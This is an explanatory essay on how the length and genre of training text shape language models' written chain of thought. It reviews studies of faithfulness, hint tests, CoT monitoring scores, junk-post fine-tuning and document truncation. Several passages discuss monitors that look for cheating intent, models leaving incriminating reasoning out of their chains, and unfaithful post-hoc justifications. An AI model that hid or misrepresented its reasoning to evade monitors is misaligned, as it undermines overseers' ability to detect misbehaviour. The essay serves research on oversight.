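# How the length and genre of pretraining text affect whether language models write out their reasoning

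## Training text, written reasoning and how both are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question. This tends to improve answers on hard problems, and people can read it. Developers use monitors to check the CoT for signs that a model intends to cheat on a task or mislead a user. Monitoring works only if the model writes out its reasoning and that reasoning is related to what the model does.

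A model's habit of writing out its reasoning may come from its pretraining text, which it learned from before anyone trained it to reason. Those texts range from a dozen words to hundreds of pages, and they also differ by genre. A textbook may include the working for a problem where a forum post gives only the result. These differences might affect how much a model writes, whether it stops early or skips the reasoning, and whether the reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. As of December 2026, no known study varies the length or genre of a large model's pretraining text and also measures the last of these effects, so the evidence comes from studies that each test only part of the connection.

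### Where developers choose the text

Language models are pretrained to predict the next token in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" 0.33, with the rest spread over other words. To generate text, the model picks a word from this distribution, appends it and predicts again. In training, the document supplies the true next word, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.8 for a probability of 0.44 and about 2.5 for 0.08. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty. There is no separate signal for what a good answer looks like, so the model learns to predict whatever usually follows a problem in its training text, whether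 that is a worked solution or a bare answer.

Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training a language model: pretraining on a vast collection of text, instruction tuning on requests paired with good responses, and preference training on pairs of better and worse responses. Recent models are trained in more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages most clearly, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of that family of models.

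The Olmo team pretrained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. It dropped web documents that were too short or too long, sorted the rest by topic and quality, and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Midtraining used the same prediction objective but only 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 8% of that text was reasoning traces (chains of thought), written by other models. The team kept question-and-answer and chat-style data out of pretraining and saved it for midtraining and later stages. After midtraining, it trained the models on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to teach them to handle long documents.

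The result is a base model, which then goes through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer chooses entire responses for the model to imitate. The "Think" version of Olmo 3 learned from examples with long thinking traces, while the "Instruct" version learned to answer concisely without them. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies problems and a reward, and the model learns from text it writes itself.

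Continued pretraining means further next-token training of an already trained model on a new body of text, for instance to adapt it to law or medicine. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, defines midtraining as "capability-oriented continued pre-training", so the distinction between the two terms is largely a matter of convention.

Training documents vary widely in length. Dividing tokens by documents in Olmo 3's source pools gives about 840 tokens for an average web page and 9,600 for a science PDF. A flashcard made from a Reddit thread averages 58 tokens, and a trace from the reasoning model QwQ averages 10,900. Because the training penalty is averaged over tokens, not documents, one such trace carries as much weight as more than 180 flashcards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, in which long reasoning traces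 dominated the longest documents in the mix and skewed the model toward reasoning-style outputs. The developers therefore cut back the traces for the long-context stage.

### One sum, three answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, reproduces a well-known example in which the task is to find how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3.

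- **Direct answer:** "11."
- **Brief chain of thought:** "Two cans hold 2 × 3 = 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11."
- **Long chain of thought:** "Two cans of three is 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Wait, does 'buys 2 cans' mean he already had some? The problem mentions only 5 balls, so no. Counting up by cans: 5, 8, 11. That agrees. The answer is 11."

The long version is invented, but real ones look much like it. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's attempt at a competition problem. The model wrote 1,088 tokens in 15 steps, reached the right answer about halfway through, and then went back and forth on whether to accept it. *Chain of Draft* (2025) instead tests a prompt that asks for at most five words per step. This would shorten the brief chain above to something like "2 × 3 = 6; 5 + 6 = 11" without dropping a step.

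### Length, completeness, legibility, faithfulness

That last example separates length, the number of tokens, from completeness, which is whether the chain contains the steps someone would need to get to the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call completeness "coverage" and have another language model score it from 0 to 4. They score legibility, whether a person can follow the text, on a separate scale. A chain in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and the maximum for coverage, and neither scale penalizes wordiness. Five reasoning models averaged between 95% and nearly 100% on both scales, but these averages cover only hard questions that the models answered correctly.

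Those scores do not establish faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues deliberately do not assess faithfulness, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process and compare it with the written reasoning. A correct answer does not indicate faithfulness either, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent association between unfaithfulness and correctness.

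Long reasoning can be unfaithful. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an example by fine-tuning an Olmo 3 model to write the full original derivation for puzzles whose prompts already stated the answer. The derivation is complete and readable, but the model doesn't need it because it can copy the answer from the prompt.

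For reasoning that is short and, as far as one can test, faithful, there is an example in Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The question says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3, got 7.2% and picked that option. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. The continued chain arrived at 6%, which was not on the list, and settled on another option, 4.67%, and the model gave that as its answer. A couple of sentences were carrying the result. (Some of this may be plain copying, since the altered chain ended by naming an option.)

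### What gets cut short, and by what

Four different events go by similar names.

Output truncation happens when a response hits its token limit before it is finished. The model might have reasoned well with more room. Document truncation happens during data preparation, when a training text is too long for the training sequence and loses its end. In thought-skipping, the model answers with no reasoning or leaves out steps it had planned, without any external cutoff. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) observed something close to thought-skipping in Llama-3-8B, which in many of their trials produced an empty chain or only a string of end-of-text markers. All three problems can leave a short or missing chain of reasoning, so a drop in average length is not enough to identify the cause.

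The fourth is an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut finished chains, which averaged four sentences, after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. If the answer is the same with no chain at all, the reasoning probably came after the conclusion. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of grade-school science questions and one of elementary science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The model scored 96% on the easiest science set with or without a chain, while in algebra the chain raised its score from 28% to 43%. However, the answers did not always depend on the chain in proportion to how much it improved accuracy. On a logic test, the chain added only one point of accuracy, but the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra.

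*LIFT* (2025) uses a finer version of the same test, which records the fall in the answer's probability and not just whether the answer flips. For step *i* of a chain, the score is

log p(answer | question, whole chain) − log p(answer | question, steps before *i*).

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the whole chain and 0.3 when the chain stops before step 3, then step 3 and everything after it score log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. A score near zero means the earlier steps had already determined the answer.

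### The hint test

Cutting a chain of reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the chain omits something else that influenced the answer. To test for omissions, researchers introduce a known influence and check whether the chain mentions it.

In Zaman and Srivastava's version, the model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favors one of the other options, chosen at random. The test keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, and a second model judges whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. A chain counts as faithful only if it does. Across three small models, three datasets and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this kind of failure as a shortcut, in which the prompt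 influences the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava reproduce the result but argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any account of it in prose has to leave things out. They offer two main pieces of evidence for this argument.

Sampling more reasoning chains made a mention of the hint more likely, but mainly for the professor hint. With that hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for gemma-3-4b and below 50% for the two Llama models. Even the 90% figure is compatible with a low rate per chain. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention about 89% of the time, but a monitor normally reads only one chain. Extra samples made almost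 no difference with the other two hints, one in the prompt's metadata and one that marked the suggested option with black squares.

The second piece of evidence is better. The researchers took reasoning chains that models had written after seeing the professor hint, but that never mentioned it, and attached them to the original question without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer still rose for every model and dataset, so part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning, which was not merely added afterwards. All of these results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and no special reasoning training.

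Researchers also disagree about what "faithfulness" means. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which first circulated in 2025, makes completeness one of four requirements of faithfulness, so on its definition an omitted hint counts directly against faithfulness. Keeping completeness and faithfulness separate seems more useful, because they call for different remedies. But the objection is little help to someone trying to detect the hint's influence, because the chain may well have helped cause the answer without telling readers about the professor.

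### Scoring a monitor

Some researchers therefore ask the more practical question of how well a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, calls this monitorability. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, so faithful reasoning in French does not help a monitor that cannot read French.

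Their score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

Suppose that a model cheats in 50 of 200 transcripts, and the monitor flags 40 of those 50 and correctly passes 135 of the 150 honest ones. The rates are 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is their product, 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything gets 0 because it never passes an honest transcript. The score does not change when cheating becomes rarer, as long as the two rates stay the same. With 5,000 honest transcripts instead of 150, the same monitor would still score 0.72, but it would raise 500 false alarms, and the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 73% to 7%. The score can therefore be used to compare models with different rates of misbehavior, but a monitor with a good score may still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms.

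Hint tests need an adjustment because a model may pick the hinted option by luck. In Guan and colleagues' example, the model picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must therefore account for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers, and a monitor that flags at least that share gets full credit for true positives. For the true negative rate, Guan and colleagues take the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint.

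### Why the reasoning is on the page at all

Monitoring of this kind assumes externalized reasoning, which a model carries out in written tokens and not only in its internal computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect models to reason this way.

One reason a model writes out its reasoning is that it needs to. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to the early ones only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. If a task takes a long enough series of dependent steps, the model therefore has to write some of them down. This need is fairly easy to measure. Liu and colleagues chose puzzles that a small model solved less than 20% of the time without a chain of thought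 and more than 90% of the time with one.

Models often write out steps even when they could manage without them. A monitor can catch things in these steps too, but less dependably, because a model could stop writing them and still do the task. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from this tendency and how much from models needing to write out their reasoning. Even a model that needs to write out some of its reasoning could leave out the incriminating part, and some harmful acts may take little reasoning.

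The dangers they list come mostly from later training and new architectures. But they also credit pretraining with a strong "natural language prior", the reason models use these tokens roughly as people use words, so training text could also affect written reasoning. Text that made a model better at silent calculation would mean it needed to write out its reasoning on fewer problems. Text full of bare answers could weaken a model's tendency to write out its reasoning without changing how often it needs to. Both models would write less, so token counts alone could not distinguish them. Testing them on hard problems with written reasoning switched off could distinguish them, because only the first model would have improved.

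## Further training on short social media posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained finished chat models further on posts from Twitter/X and examined the effect on their written reasoning. This experiment comes closest to a direct test, but the models had already learned to reason in writing, so it tests whether new text can disrupt that habit, not how the habit first forms.

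### How the researchers chose the posts

The researchers started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. They called a post junk if it held people's attention in a trivial way, and they tried two definitions of that.

Under one definition, based on engagement, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens, the median for the collection, and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined, which put them in the top 3% for engagement. Control posts had more than 100 tokens, longer than 99% of the collection, and no engagement. The researchers found only 1.22 million tokens of control posts, so they cut the junk set to about the same size. That many tokens comes to more than 40,000 junk posts but at most about 12,000 control posts. If each post ended with a stop marker, the junk set had over three times as many markers, which could affect when a model learns to stop.

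The other definition sorted posts by quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled each post as junk or high-quality, using a prompt that listed clickbait, conspiracy theories and very brief posts without substance as junk. The prompt also listed clear reasoning as a sign of high quality, so this definition combines a post's length and topic with whether it shows its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

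Xing and colleagues trained four models: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Thinking, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. Only Qwen3 4B Thinking was built for long reasoning. For each definition of junk, they made mixtures with 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 0% junk. After this continued pretraining, they fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, because the posts had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. The baseline was a copy of each model fine-tuned on the Alpaca examples but not trained on any posts.

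### What happened to the scores

The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 hard multiple-choice questions on grade-school science. A second benchmark, RULER, tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, here 4,096 tokens. Llama's scores, in percent, with the engagement definition were as follows.

| Share of short, popular posts | ARC-Challenge without CoT | ARC-Challenge with CoT | RULER |
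|---|---|---|---|
| No posts (baseline) | 47.5 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 46.2 | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 46.2 | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 43.4 | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 44.5 | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 41.6 | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Llama scored 14.9 points lower with CoT after training on the 100% junk mixture than after training on the 0% mixture, and 4.6 points lower without CoT. CoT still raised the all-junk model's score, but by 15.6 points instead of 25.9. Some of that benefit may come from the test format, since tests without CoT typically compare the probabilities of the listed options, while CoT tests have the model write out an answer.

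Defining junk by quality produced a smaller effect and a different pattern. Llama scored 67.7% with CoT after training on junk alone and 76.6% after training on high-quality posts alone. After training on a mixture with only 20% high-quality posts, it scored 77.6%.

The other three models lost less than Llama. Training on short, popular posts instead of long, unpopular ones lowered the CoT score from 88.0% to 83.5% for the larger Qwen2.5, from 38.1% to 31.4% for the smaller one, and from 90.3% to 86.4% for Qwen3. Qwen3 still scored 90.2% when 80% of the training data was junk. The average loss across the four models was 7.5 points, and Llama accounts for half of it. The researchers used Llama for nearly all their follow-up analysis, so the most detailed results come from the model that lost the most.

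On RULER, Llama still found single facts almost perfectly after training only on junk data, but it did much worse when it had to track several things at once. Its score for finding every variable with a given value fell from 86.3% to 22.4%, and its score for finding the values of three keys fell from 96.2% to 35.6%.

### Most wrong answers came without reasoning

To find out how the reasoning had gone wrong, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge into five types:

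- **No thinking:** the model answered without any reasoning.
- **No plan:** it reasoned but did not first break the problem into steps.
- **Skipped steps:** it set out a plan and did not complete it.
- **Wrong logic:** the plan itself was flawed.
- **Factual error:** it got something wrong about the subject.

Their prompt illustrates skipped steps with a response that begins with a plan to identify candidate elements and then compare their weights. The response names hydrogen and carbon, then gives an answer without comparing them.

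The researchers count the first three types as thought-skipping. This definition is broad, because a response can lack a plan without missing any reasoning. For example, the brief solution to the tennis-ball problem in the previous section has no plan, but it contains every step a reader needs.

Models did no thinking in more than 70% of failures in every condition compared, and in 84% after training on short, popular posts. In a separate tally that gives each of the 501 wrong answers from the model trained on those posts only one label, 74.8% had no thinking, 10.6% had no plan and 1.2% skipped steps. Together, these three kinds of thought-skipping made up 86.6% of its wrong answers.

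The share was high in every condition, so junk posts were not the main reason Llama left out its reasoning when it failed. The tallies cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a model skipped its reasoning and was right. They also count missing reasoning rather than tokens, so they can't be used to tell whether the remaining chains were shorter. The 76% agreement with human judges applies to the labels on posts, not to the labels on failures.

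### Separating length from popularity

Since the junk posts were both short and popular, Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with one criterion at a time. The table shows how many points Llama lost when they trained it on the junk set instead of the matching control set.

| How they selected posts | Loss on ARC-Challenge with CoT | Loss on RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 10.0 | 16.9 |
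| Popularity only | 16.6 | 13.7 |
| Both | 17.6 | 19.5 |

The popularity of the posts mattered more than their length for reasoning, while length mattered more for long texts. The training text does not include like counts, so anything a model learned from popular posts must have come from their wording or content.

Llama's reasoning score fell by 16.6 points, but not because the popular posts were short. They make up 2.84% of the collection's posts and 2.86% of its tokens, so they are about average in length. Posts with no engagement make up 42.68% of the posts but only 38.99% of the tokens, so the popular posts are about 10% longer on average than the ignored ones.

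The short, popular posts (the junk) were more negative in tone, angrier and more often in the first person than the long, ignored ones (the control). They were not more repetitive, since 5.1% of junk posts were exact duplicates, against 14.1% of control posts, and the range of vocabulary was similar. The researchers leave open which property of popular posts causes the damage.

The 10-point loss from length also depends on the comparison with long posts. The paper's October 2026 revision adds two control sets of the same size, one a random sample of posts and the other from C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages.

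| Text used to train Llama further | ARC-Challenge with CoT | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Short posts of any popularity | 65.7 | 73.2 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on short posts lowered scores on the reasoning test about as much as training on web pages. The two scores differ by 0.9 points, and with 1,172 questions, each has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. Scores also vary between versions of the same condition, since the model trained on long, unpopular posts scored 72.1% in one of the paper's comparisons and 74.9% in another. The apparent effect of short text may therefore be mostly the loss that ordinarily comes from training a finished model on new text, with long posts doing unusually little harm. Short text does seem to damage the use of long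 contexts, since on RULER, Llama scored 17 points lower after training on short posts than after training on web pages.

The types of failure also differed. After training on short posts of any popularity, Llama got 402 questions wrong. Of those answers, only 29.8% had no reasoning, while 35.9% had reasoning without a plan and 33.3% had factual errors. Xing and colleagues conclude that brevity contributes to the loss of structured reasoning, but that brevity and popularity together make the model much more likely to leave reasoning out.

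The counts behind these percentages complicate that conclusion. Wrong answers with no reasoning rose from about 120 after short posts to about 375 after short, popular ones, an increase of 255. But total wrong answers rose by only 99, because wrong answers with some reasoning fell from about 282 to 126. Many of the failures without reasoning therefore seem to have replaced failures with reasoning, and Llama would probably have gotten many of those questions wrong even if it had written out some reasoning.

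The 29.8% is also far below the 70% or more that the researchers found in every condition of their first analysis. Either the two analyses are not comparable, or short posts alone did not make Llama leave out its reasoning more often when it failed.

### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues tested whether training on junk had changed only the format of Llama's answers and left its ability to reason intact. Without training the model further, they gave it a critique of its answer and asked for a new one.

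When Llama wrote its own critiques, it skipped its reasoning less often but made even more mistakes than without them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, Llama skipped its reasoning less often and made fewer mistakes, and after six rounds it skipped its reasoning about as often as the baseline model. The researchers take this as evidence that the damage is not limited to format.

The self-critique result supports them, since self-critique restored the reasoning but not the right answers. But Llama 3 8B may never have been good at finding its own mistakes, and running the baseline through the same procedure would have tested that. The success with GPT-4o-mini's critiques is harder to interpret, because a stronger model that points out specific errors of fact and logic is supplying some of the reasoning itself.

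They also tried to repair the models with more training. One approach increased the Alpaca fine-tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts. The other trained the model on up to 1.2 million tokens of the control posts and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Adding Alpaca examples helped more than adding control posts, but the best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the baseline on ARC-Challenge with CoT and 9 points below it on RULER.

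The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalized. Their results fit that view, but neither repair set was well suited to restoring written reasoning. The token counts imply that the average Alpaca example has only about 120 tokens, including the instruction, which is little more than the minimum for a "long" post. A more direct attempt at repair would use text with written-out reasoning, such as worked solutions or reasoning traces.

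### Could something else explain the result?

As of December 2026, no independent team is known to have repeated the experiment, so the available checks are mostly the researchers' own.

The Alpaca examples alone can't explain the gap between the junk and control models, because every model was fine-tuned on the same ones. The gap also appeared before that fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge without CoT, Llama scored 36.6% after junk posts and 41.8% after control posts, and the Alpaca examples raised those scores to 40.9% and 48.0%.

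That check did not include CoT, however, so Alpaca may still have taught the models to answer without reasoning, and junk posts may have made them more susceptible to this. The fine-tuning itself does seem to have lowered performance. The original Llama scored 53.2% on the same test, while the baseline copy, which had seen the Alpaca examples but no posts, scored 47.5%. A cause shared by all the models would also explain why missing reasoning was so common in every condition.

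*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines a similar loss, in which small reasoning models stop producing explicit reasoning when developers fine-tune them on answers without reasoning traces. It followed four models, mainly on a chemistry dataset, and tested them every 100 training steps. Answer-only fine-tuning is a common way to adapt a model, so an experiment on pretraining text that ends with training on short instruction examples needs to rule it out as the cause of any loss of reasoning.

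Another problem is that the experiment used only 1.22 million tokens of posts, about one five-millionth of what the Olmo team used to pretrain its models. The posts probably had a visible effect largely because they came late in training and, in the worst case, were not mixed with other text. The damage also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. These are Llama's scores on ARC-Challenge without CoT.

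| Learning rate | Junk posts | Control posts |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the usual rate | 46.3 | 50.4 |
| Usual rate | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| Ten times the usual rate | 25.2 | 37.0 |

At the highest rate, the junk-trained model scored close to chance on four-option questions, but the control model had also become much worse. The gap between them appeared at every rate and was already there after one pass through the posts, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one training recipe.

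Llama 3 70B also scored lower on the same test after further training on short, popular posts. Its score fell from 57.8% to 52.7%, a drop of 5.1 points, close to the 5.9 points that the 8B model lost. But Xing and colleagues report no results with control posts and no CoT scores for the 70B model, so part of its loss could come from further training of any kind.

Ordinary pretraining mixes social media posts with much other text, and the researchers say that their experiment does not simulate it. They estimate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of The Pile, a public pretraining collection. Llama scored only 0.9 points lower with CoT, and no lower on RULER, after training on their mixture with 20% junk than after training on the mixture with none. This is only a rough comparison to ordinary pretraining, because the other 80% was long posts and not general web text. Still,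 the result suggests that junk in a mixed collection does much less harm than junk alone.

### Lost ability or lost habit

A model that has only stopped writing out its reasoning should do as well as before on questions it answers directly. Llama lost 4.6 points without CoT, so stopping written reasoning is not the whole explanation. But it lost more than three times as much with CoT, as one would expect if it had also become less inclined to reason in writing, or worse at it. The smallest Qwen model lost 6.7 points with CoT and almost nothing without it. Its score without CoT was already only 30%, not far above guessing, and had little room to fall, so this is only weak evidence that the change was limited to written reasoning.

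*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) offers some support for the habit explanation. It argues that light fine-tuning teaches a model to "format its existing reasoning ability into an explicit chain of thought" rather than to reason. If a small amount of text can add that format, a small amount might also remove it. This is an interpretation, though, and the self-critique experiment suggests it doesn't fully explain Llama's losses, because Llama resumed writing out its reasoning and still gave wrong answers.

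Comparing the accuracy of junk-trained and control models on only the responses that contain reasoning would help show whether junk training mainly made models write out their reasoning less often or also made the reasoning worse. Xing and colleagues classified only the failures, so this accuracy can't be calculated from their tallies. The comparison would need care because models may reason more often on harder questions. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* uses metrics that make this kind of distinction, separating models whose valid reasoning performs poorly from models that no longer produce valid reasoning.

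Skipping the reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 82% on a set of commonsense questions without CoT and 80% with it. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several unstated steps, CoT raised the score from 63% to 71%. A model that answered the commonsense questions directly would lose no accuracy, but a monitor would have no reasoning to read.

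Thought-skipping also does not measure faithfulness, because it records only whether reasoning is missing. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity to push it toward answering "yes" to a sports question. The model changed its answer and supported it with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This claim was not what had changed the answer, but Xing and colleagues' scheme would count it as a factual error, not as thought-skipping. A model trained on short posts could also write a single sentence that faithfully explains its answer. Testing whether the junk-trained models' reasoning is faithful would take a hint test or a similar experiment, and no one is known to have run one.

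## Document length: when a model stops and which facts it sees together

The experiment with social media posts did not establish how document length could change a model's reasoning, but there are two likely ways. A model learns from its training documents how soon texts tend to end, so short ones might lead it to stop early. The documents also determine which facts the model sees together, and a model that has never seen two facts in the same text may need to write out the step that connects them.

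### How a model learns to stop

Developers usually add a special end-of-text token after each training document. The model learns to predict this token like any other, and its response ends when it produces one. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes the model as deciding at every position whether to continue or stop.

The right probability for the end-of-text token depends on the training documents. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives it as

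P(end | text so far) = P(a document is exactly this text) / P(a document begins with this text).

If 1,000 training documents begin with the same sentence and 20 of them end there, the model should assign a 2% probability to the document ending after that sentence.

Suppose a model ignores the content and has the same chance of ending after every token. If its training documents average 50 tokens, that chance is 1 in 50, and the probability of reaching token 500 is about (1 − 1/50)^500, or 0.004%. If they average 2,000 tokens, the probability is about (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or 78%. Documents 40 times as long make a response of at least 500 tokens about 19,000 times as likely.

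Real models behave differently because their chance of stopping depends on the content. For example, a text is more likely to end after a joke in a post than after the first of two cases in a proof. The chance also depends on how long the text already is. Suppose that half of a model's training documents average 50 tokens and half average 2,000. At the start of a text, the chance of ending is about 1% per token. After 200 tokens, the text is almost certainly one of the long ones, and the chance has fallen to about 0.09%. Training on short documents therefore need not shorten everything a model writes. It should have the most effect when a prompt resembles the start of a short text, as a question might if most questions in the training data came with one-line answers.

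*How Much is Left?* (2026) used linear probes to read a model's internal states as it wrote, and found that these states encode how many tokens remain. This is evidence that models do more than apply a fixed chance of stopping at each token. With a fixed chance, the expected remaining length would be the same at every position, so there would be nothing to encode.

Learning to stop may also affect how well a model handles long text. Newman and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to close nested brackets, some with an end marker after each example and some without, and tested them on sequences about ten times as long. The networks trained without markers scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on closing the right bracket, while those trained with markers scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The internal states of the networks trained with markers tracked position in the sequence, and these states broke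 down beyond the lengths seen in training. If large models behaved similarly, one trained on short texts might reason worse, and not just less, when it had to write more. But the advantage of training without markers was less consistent in the researchers' translation test, and modern transformers are very different from these networks.

### Cutting documents to fit

Models train on sequences of a fixed length, and few documents are exactly that long. The usual solution is to join all the documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and sequences of 8 tokens. Cutting every 8 tokens splits three of the documents, including two that would each have fit in one sequence.

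Their alternative, Best-fit Packing, splits only the 14-token document, into pieces of 8 and 6. It then groups the pieces without cutting them again, for instance into sequences of 8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3 tokens. Both methods need four sequences. On real collections of web text and code, Best-fit Packing needed at most 0.01% more sequences than the usual method. Most of the documents had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so most of the cuts it avoided were unnecessary.

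Ding and colleagues pretrained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with each method. Best-fit Packing improved reading comprehension by 4.7% and the use of information in the prompt by 16.8%, both in relative terms. It also reduced statements that contradicted the prompt or had no basis in it by up to 58.3%. These tests show that cutting documents harms a model's performance, but they don't measure how long its reasoning is.

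Joining and cutting documents keeps every end marker but puts some in misleading places. Freeburg (2026) calculates in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that *Moby-Dick* becomes 35 fragments in sequences of 8,192 tokens. If the book starts at the beginning of a sequence, its last fragment has about 6,200 tokens, so the text appears to end after that many tokens instead of 285,000. Few documents are nearly that long, though. In a web collection that Freeburg also examined, the median document has 244 tokens.

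Some developers instead discard whatever exceeds the limit, especially in fine-tuning. The end marker then disappears along with the ending.

### Cutting off examples can lengthen reasoning

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, measured how truncating training examples affects a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from a Gemini model. One training run limited sequences to 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74% of the examples, while the other allowed 32,768 tokens and truncated none.

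| Test | Accuracy with 4,096 | Thinking tokens with 4,096 | Accuracy with 32,768 | Thinking tokens with 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 20,721 | 50.0% | 6,984 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 90.0% | 5,324 | 91.0% | 3,268 |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 52.5% | 6,841 | 53.0% | 3,568 |

The model trained on shorter sequences wrote about three times as much on AIME24 and gave fewer right answers. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to the shorter limit cutting off many training examples before the answer. The model therefore had less practice at moving from reasoning to an answer, which made it less likely to begin an answer at any point in its reasoning.

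They did not test this explanation separately, but the lengths support it. The examples that were not cut off all had at most 4,096 tokens, so a model that imitated the length of complete examples should have written less. The model trained with that limit wrote more on all three tests. But the average for AIME24 may exaggerate the typical difference. The test has only 30 problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues mention that their models sometimes get stuck in endless loops, so a few such responses could account for much of the 20,721-token average. The accuracy gap on AIME24 is six problems.

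A longer limit makes little difference once most examples fit within it. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) compared limits of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 examples. The resulting models wrote reasoning of similar length.

Developers can also train a model to stop reasoning without training it on the reasoning that comes before. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an exploratory experiment in which developers cut reasoning traces at 20,000 tokens, inserted the token that closes the reasoning, and, in one version, trained the model only on that token. Training on the long traces would also have taught the model to write "Alternatively" more often, and so to reason for longer.

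A model can fail to stop even when its latest training examples contain no long reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* reports that after fine-tuning on chemistry answers without reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model left its reasoning unfinished in 41.8% of responses. Nearly all of these (39.8% of all responses) reached the 32,768-token limit. The fine-tuning may have disrupted the model's reasoning without showing it where to end.

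### The longest examples can set the limit

Removing long examples has the opposite effect to cutting them off. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated why the models of the time rarely wrote more than 2,000 words, even when the prompt called for 10,000. They fine-tuned the base model GLM-4-9B separately on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples, each leaving out examples whose responses exceeded a different length limit.

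| Longest response allowed in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

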